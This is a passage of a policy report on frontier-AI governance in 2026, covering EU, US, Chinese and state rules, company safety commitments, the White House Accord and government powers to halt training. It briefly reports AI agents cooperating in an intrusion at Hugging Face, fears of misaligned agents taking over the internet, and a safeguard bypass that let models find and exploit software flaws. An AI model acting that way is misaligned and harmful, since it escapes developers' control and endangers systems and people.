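The rules also have different purposes. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, as applying to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exclude models not offered to the public in China, which could include those a laboratory uses for its own research. In Carvao's view, the Chinese and US governments both want to examine powerful models earlier, but China's system is also a means of controlling information. Passing its assessment provides little evidence about whether a model could escape human control.

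European law covers a wider range of risks than the FRONTIER Act. Developers of the most advanced models must deal with risks including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The FRONTIER Act concentrates on single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would also accept mitigation as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and a Chinese rule that copied this exclusion would exempt state projects.

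The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover would be $600 million. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to last 600 days to cost as much, although a company could commit several at once. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a far harsher penalty of 20 years in prison for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. China's measures rely more on the government's power to suspend a service. These differences matter less than they seem to, because each country's rule only has to deter companies in that country. But a fine may not deter a laboratory whose government wants it to win, even if it is large enough to deter a private company.

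The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models are newer than the rules themselves, dating from August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, some about model safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The need for such powers was already apparent. Brando Benifei, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

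There is more agreement on the basic duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares European rules, American state rules and companies' own proposals, and finds four elements in all of them: a written safety plan, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and measures to reduce the risks. These would be the easiest duties for Washington to match. Few other countries could join quickly. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI could act on their findings.

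Congress was not close to passing a bill. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, had hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it in November. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, which China's Interim Measures do not mention.

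## Laboratory commitments: what companies have promised and what can be enforced

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so AI companies set most of the limits on how they train and test those models. A company can adopt a promise in a day and can usually drop it just as quickly. The promise can apply to decisions inside the laboratory that no regulator sees.

### How well companies kept their early promises

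In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary promises to the Biden White House. These included having outside experts test new models before release and protecting unreleased model weights from theft. More companies joined over the following year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*.

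*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into specific criteria and scores 16 companies on public evidence that they met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The method counts only what companies disclose, so some of the 11 may have had good security that they did not make public, but outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

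At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI from China, each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which made it hard for anyone to check whether they were keeping the central promise they made in Seoul.

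In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments through an industry association. They promised to set up safety teams and test their models for weaknesses, but did not specify a point at which they would stop.

Companies and their critics also disagreed about what the promises meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company, which had labelled the first release "experimental", said it was keeping its promises.

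Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop, committing in its 2023 policy to pause training more capable models if the required safeguards were not ready. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

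Both companies were responding to the same problem that governments face with national caps. A government can at least threaten to lift its cap if its rival does not match it. Anthropic had little to bargain with, because its rivals might have welcomed its pause.

### Government testing before release

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a small unit of the US Commerce Department access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and made further testing agreements with developers in May 2026. The unit's staff can tell a company that a model is dangerously good at hacking but cannot stop its release. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls the unit a bit player and notes that Britain's equivalent is far larger and more powerful.

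President Trump set up a broader voluntary review by executive order on June 2, 2026. The order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days. A power company could use the time to fix software flaws that the model finds, although 30 days is short for repairing old control systems.

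The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Secrecy makes sense for tests of cyberattack skills, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether a model passed for good reasons. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House that September to release its review framework so that Congress could use it to write its own rules.

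Officials have other powers that can make a voluntary review hard to refuse, such as the export controls they applied to Anthropic that summer. The larger gap is that a review before release does not cover a company's internal use and testing of a model, where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face intrusion and AI's growing role in building new AI as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. By 2026, he thought that an extra year or two of studying the existing models could greatly reduce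 the risk.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose to halt training. As a first step, each company would give a team from an independent organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, examine how it trained its models, and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Next, companies in democratic countries would adopt common limits with government help. An attempt to coordinate with China would follow.

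Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need to pace development. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too.

This kind of access can give outsiders information they would not otherwise have. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff that autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That estimate would be useful to a government deciding whether to pace AI.

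But Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who needs the company's permission also has to worry about losing access after an unwelcome report. A company could keep evaluators away from one secret project and still truthfully say it had evaluators on site.

### The White House Accord

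Less than three weeks after Amodei's September essay, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four "layers of controls and audits" for frontier models. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced dates for putting them into practice on December 3, 2026.

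| Layer | Milestone announced on December 3 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | The announcement, and the standards if the company publishes them |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Form it by December 31 | Whether the team exists |
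| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by December 31 | Who the auditor is, if the company discloses it |
| Independent committee of the board | "Aim" to hold a meeting by January 31 to review compliance | Whether the committee met |

Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, makes the most detailed criticism of the Accord's wording. The committee reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks and can require companies to accept conditions. By law, these conditions must be effective, verifiable and capable of being monitored and enforced. Martin applies the same test to the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

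The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He found "will" only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

The closing lines use firmer language. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the leaders wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that ignored the four layers would therefore struggle to argue that it had only expressed an opinion, but it could still choose a weak version of each. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, pointed out that the text defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls", as reported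 in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

The December dates make the Accord easier to verify, since anyone can ask Meta by New Year's Day whether it has hired an auditor. They do not make the four layers more effective, because a company could meet every date and continue training at full speed. The external auditor gives the board an independent view, but the layers do not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalty for missing a date.

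Martin's larger objection is that companies will move staff and computing power into safety only if this pays as well as making their models more capable, or if failures become expensive enough. He cites Anthropic's leaked accounts, which showed an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 even though revenue had grown more than tenfold to $4.6 billion. A company in that position needs new models to sell, and the Accord does not change this.

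Mark Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, defended the Accord as a significant positive step because the leaders of every major American laboratory had committed to internal controls and several layers of audits. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), he thought this should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law over time might make sense. The Accord might make this easier, since companies that already have auditors and board committees would have less reason to oppose a law requiring them.

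Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew the pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order. Amodei signed and welcomed the Accord, but he also thinks nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. He argues that one company's retreat from its promises would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

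### Anthropic's six-week delay and the proposed waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law that would slow development at particular points. Companies would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked when a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

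Anthropic adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The company describes this as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to join them.

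Anthropic estimates that the length of task a model can finish doubles about every four months, which gives a rough idea of the size of these delays. At that rate, task length grows by about 8% in 14 days, 27% in six weeks, and 40% to 67% in 60 to 90 days. A 14-day wait is therefore barely noticeable against the trend, while the proposed legal wait would be substantial. Neither would slow progress by the full amount, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The AI Futures Project's version of the same idea would have made companies wait nine months.

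The six-week delay was a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei called it very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI, he also estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. He promised a longer delay if safety work was not far enough along by January. But Anthropic set this condition itself and has not said what result would satisfy it. Its embedded evaluators could check whether the run had started, but would have trouble judging whether safety work was far enough along to start it.

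Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts they would be hard for a determined company to get around. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. An agreement with China could change Amodei's mind if he opposes a pause only because China would not join, but not if he thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risks anyway.

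### What deception, securities and contract law can enforce

A company that makes a public promise may create a legal duty without intending to. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. The FTC would have a strong case if OpenAI told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had. Publicly announcing that it was dismissing its auditor would probably not be deceptive. Anthropic's open change of policy in February 2026 would be hard to challenge for the same reason.

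Facebook's privacy promises show how slow the remedy can be. The FTC accused the company of breaking them, and Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order to stop misleading its users. The $5 billion penalty came in 2019, after the FTC found that Facebook had violated that order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, and if a penalty against an AI company also took seven years, the company could train several generations of models in that time.

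The FTC also chooses which cases to bring, and customers cannot sue under its statute. In the autumn of 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson had also warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The FTC would have more difficulty with promises about internal research, such as waiting 14 days before using a new model in the laboratory, because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

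Investors can sue for their losses if a company makes a false statement about something important to them. If the statement was in the documents for the company's first share sale, they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. These rights became more important when Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026 and raised $81 billion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can also impose fines. In March 2024, two investment firms paid it a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

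Courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit over an insurer's general statements about its commitment to following the rules. A court would probably also dismiss a suit over an AI company's statement that "safety is our priority," but probably not one over a false statement that the company had postponed a training run until January. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to make safety promises vaguer.

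Securities law protects investors' money, which may have little to do with public safety. A company that secretly broke a promise to pause might earn more for its shareholders, at least until someone found out. Investors did not punish Anthropic for delaying a new model, as its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though other news may have contributed.

A contract is the most direct way to make a promise enforceable, because the parties can specify what the company must do and what happens if it does not. Martin's former committee obtains strong agreements because companies want its approval for a deal. The penalty for breaking one can be as high as the value of the deal. The federal government could similarly use its position as a customer by buying models only from companies that admit embedded evaluators. If a company expelled the evaluators, the government could end the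 contract and claim compensation.

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so an agency that was satisfied with a model could ignore a company's breach, and members of the public could not sue over it. Courts also prefer awarding money to ordering a company to act, and the damages for a skipped safety test are hard to calculate. Companies could contract with one another and set the payment for a breach in advance, but a joint promise to slow development could expose them to antitrust suits.

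### The California and New York laws

California has turned companies' own safety policies into legal duties. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the federal pre-release review does not cover.

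California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about whether an AI laboratory is following its own framework, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. In July 2025, Anthropic had proposed making it illegal for a laboratory to lie about this, according to SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development*. It endorsed SB 53 that September because it thought Congress was moving too slowly, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

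The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework and can later weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. The duty to follow the framework would then not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, although lying about that promise might still count as deception.

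A dispute in February 2026 showed that whether a company has broken a commitment can depend on how the commitment is worded. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Only California's attorney general can take such a complaint to court.

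Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face intrusion hurt nobody, so it would qualify only under another part of the definition, such as the one for a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

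The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every two hours in 2025. Bad publicity and the attorney general's power to demand answers may worry a large company more than the fine. California cannot use the law to halt a training run.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires companies to publish a safety framework. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires safety audits, and California has created a process for approving AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). State approval would help determine who counts as an independent auditor, which the White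 House Accord leaves open.

Congress could override these laws. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in September 2026 would have replaced some state rules with national ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the federal standard was too weak to justify this. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the text to clarify the states' remaining role. By November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

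### Coordinated pausing

SB 53 holds each company to its own framework, so a company that stops because its model is dangerous may still watch a competitor build a similar one. Alaga and Schuett of GovAI proposed a solution in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the first detailed design for a joint halt by AI companies. It works in five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
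2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and develop safeguards.
5. Each company resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

OpenAI followed only something like the second step of coordinated pausing when it paused some training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its competitors had no duty to pause. Under the full scheme, Anthropic and Google would have received a warning and paused similar training while researchers worked out why the agents had cooperated in the attack. OpenAI would then have fallen less far behind its competitors by pausing, and would have had less reason to resume early.

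Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise a pause among AI developers. In the simplest, each company decides voluntarily whether to pause, under pressure from the public. This could start at once, but a company may continue if it thinks doing so will help it win. In another, developers sign contracts to pause under agreed conditions. This gives them a legal claim against a company that breaks the contract, but it binds only those who sign and carries a greater antitrust risk.

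Alternatively, several developers could hire the same auditor, who would test all their models and tell them when to pause. A common auditor can compare the companies without passing one laboratory's secrets to another. If METR or a similar organisation placed evaluators in every leading American company, it would be well positioned to do this. It would still need authority to call a pause, which Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators does not provide.

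In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause when a model fails. The requirement also covers companies that would never have volunteered.

All four versions depend on the tests. A company that expects a failed test to stop its work has a reason to choose easy tests, or to avoid testing for a capability it suspects its model has. Developers also have to agree on what counts as related work, because competitors can get around too narrow a definition by using a slightly different method, and too broad a definition can shut down the industry over one laboratory's mistake. A pause among American companies would leave DeepSeek and other Chinese developers free to catch up, unless China had a similar scheme.

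## Government powers to order a halt or permit a joint one

An agreement between Trump and Xi would stop a training run only if each government could make its own companies obey. No American statute clearly lets a president order a company to stop training an AI model. A president would have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for factories, sanctions and foreign trade, or persuade the companies to stop voluntarily. A voluntary halt works best if every leading company joins, but competitors that agree to stop training may break antitrust law.

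### What the American powers can reach

The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, gives the president the broadest control over industry. Under Title I, the president can make companies put defence orders ahead of other work and can allocate materials, services and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without badly disrupting the civilian market. A president might make that finding about advanced chips and reserve much of the capacity in American data centres for government safety research. The order would leave companies less capacity for training but would not forbid it.

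One wartime precedent goes further. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines so that miners and equipment would move to metals the war effort needed. It used priority and allocation powers that Congress later took as a model for Title I. A president who stopped training runs because they were dangerous would be using the power to prevent harm rather than to redirect resources, and a court might not accept that.

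In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA in the opposite direction, to make Anthropic give up its limits on the use of Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Lawfare, a legal publication, commented that a law built around steel mills and tank factories is an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards. The DPA is better suited to collecting information. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, used it to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Officials could use a similar order to find out which runs a halt would affect.

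In early December 2026, most of the DPA was close to expiring. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* reports that a stopgap law signed on September 3 extended it, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) gives the new expiry date as December 11. Congress could extend it again. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would renew it until 2031 but allow the Title I priority power only in declared emergencies and disasters.

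The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has no expiry date. Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, the act allows him to block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. These powers could reach an AI company's foreign customers and investors, and the imported chips it trains on. Using them against a training run that an American company funds and carries out at home would be legally doubtful. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", such as films and publications, and a company might argue that model weights or a chatbot's answers qualify. In 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

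In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The decision did not affect tariffs under other statutes, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explained. It also left the president free to prohibit imports and foreign transactions, which matters more for an AI halt. But using IEEPA to stop domestic training would require reading a major new power into its general wording, which the justices refused to do for tariffs.

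The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is permanent, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends chips, software or technical information abroad, or shares controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States. These export controls do not cover training by American citizens in an American data centre. They could still disrupt it, because the leading laboratories employ many foreign researchers, who might need licences to keep working.

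The government could also threaten to stop buying from a company that went on training during a halt. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools after the company refused the Pentagon's demand for unconditional military use of Claude, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic did not give in, and a company with mostly private customers can afford to lose federal business.

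| Power | What it could reach | How fast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Chips and data-centre capacity, so training only indirectly | Days or weeks | Expires December 11 unless Congress extends it |
| DPA reporting orders | Information on training and internal use | Weeks or months | Expires December 11 unless Congress extends it |
| IEEPA | Imported chips, foreign customers and foreign investors | The same day, once the president declares an emergency | In force, but not for tariffs |
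| Export controls | Release abroad, chip exports and foreign employees' access; power over cloud access is doubtful | The same day, by letter | In force |
| Procurement | Any conduct by a company that wants federal business | The same day to stop buying; months to write new terms | In force |

### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to take two American AI models off the market. Anthropic had just released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm summary, cites press reports that an American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The method could let users have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and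 common to other companies' models.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

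The letter cited two legal grounds. The 2018 act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The letter also applied to people from every country, although the rule on military intelligence covers only particular countries.

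On June 26 a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and exempted the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, after they had lasted 18 days. He said the department had evaluated the remaining risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

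Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that such a letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm this, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

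An export control letter can therefore stop the release of an American model within a day, at least until a court intervenes. But such a letter would be a poor way to carry out a deal with China. Anthropic remained free to train its next model, and the department published neither the letter nor its reasons at the time. Beijing could not have confirmed that other American companies were under the same restriction.

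### Governing by phone call

Officials can also get a company to hold back without a formal order. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 that June at the government's request, two weeks after Anthropic lost two models overnight. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process that Trump set up on June 2.

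Companies can also lobby the president by phone. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the June order on May 21, but cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives he had invited were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to him. The mild draft they helped to stop set up a voluntary review and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

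Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calls government access to models through such back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein fear that without a settled process, officials will improvise under pressure in a serious AI emergency and overreach.

In a crisis, though, a call from the president might stop the leading companies' training runs the same afternoon, before lawyers had drafted anything. A call would be much less useful for keeping them stopped, and China would have little reason to rely on a promise that another call could undo. Threatening the companies would also carry legal risk. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress speech. A company coerced into cancelling a release could sue if it could prove what an official had said.

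### How companies could challenge a halt in court

A company formally ordered to halt would probably argue that Congress never gave the president that power. Since 2024, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to a federal agency's reading. They also expect clear wording before accepting that Congress has delegated a question of great economic importance, and a halt to frontier AI would surely raise one.

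Export controls are harder to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from the statute courts usually use to review agency actions. A challenger has to show that officials went clearly beyond their authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Little remained for a court to block after the department withdrew the order.

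If a halt were challenged in court, how long it lasted would depend on whether a judge suspended it while the case continued. In 1952 a judge blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills within three weeks, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight. The IEEPA tariffs lasted much longer. A trade court ruled against them in May 2025, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them until the Supreme Court's decision the following February, which would be long enough for a six-month AI halt to finish. Judges are reluctant to overrule the government on urgent national security matters, so an order that followed a serious AI accident would have a better chance of surviving the first hearing.

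Companies could also argue that a halt restricts free speech. Federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects computer code, at least to some degree. A cap on computation would be fairly easy to defend, because it applies whatever text a model might produce. An order that blocked a model because of the text it could produce would be harder to defend, although the government could reply that working attack code does damage regardless of the ideas it expresses.

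A company singled out by an order can also claim that officials are punishing it for its views. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. In August a federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. A halt that applied equally to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would largely avoid this problem.

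The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. An idle data centre loses a great deal of money, but courts seldom treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The owners of the gold mines that the government closed in 1942 sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958. Even a company that won such a case would normally receive money years later, so these claims are a greater risk to the federal budget than to the halt itself.

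### How China directs its developers

Chinese officials have wider legal powers than American officials and are less constrained by the courts. The Interim Measures on generative AI and broad laws on national security, data and cybersecurity give them grounds to intervene. Often they don't need a formal order, because regulators can summon a company's executives and tell them what to change.

Chinese government orders can take effect immediately. In November 2020 regulators summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended what would have been the world's largest share sale. In July 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's main ride-hailing service, days after the company had sold shares in New York. Later that month the government barred companies that taught school subjects from making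 a profit, which wiped out most of a large industry. An order to DeepSeek or Alibaba to stop a training run could probably take effect within a day.

Keeping every data centre in China idle would be harder. The government cracked down on bitcoin mining in 2021, and the country's recorded share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer. Researchers at Cambridge University later found that it had recovered to about a fifth within months, because miners had kept working in secret. Frontier training is easier to find because it needs far more specialised chips in one place. But local governments have paid for many of China's data centres and want them used, and Beijing might quietly exempt a military or state laboratory.

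The Chinese government also has to want a halt. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily objected that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Dario Amodei's essay had given grounds for suspicion by openly discussing slowing China's progress and widening the American lead.

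China's government could instruct all its companies to pause together with little risk under competition law. Companies that agreed among themselves to pause might break the country's Anti-Monopoly Law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict the development of new technology, though it allows exemptions for agreements in the public interest.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

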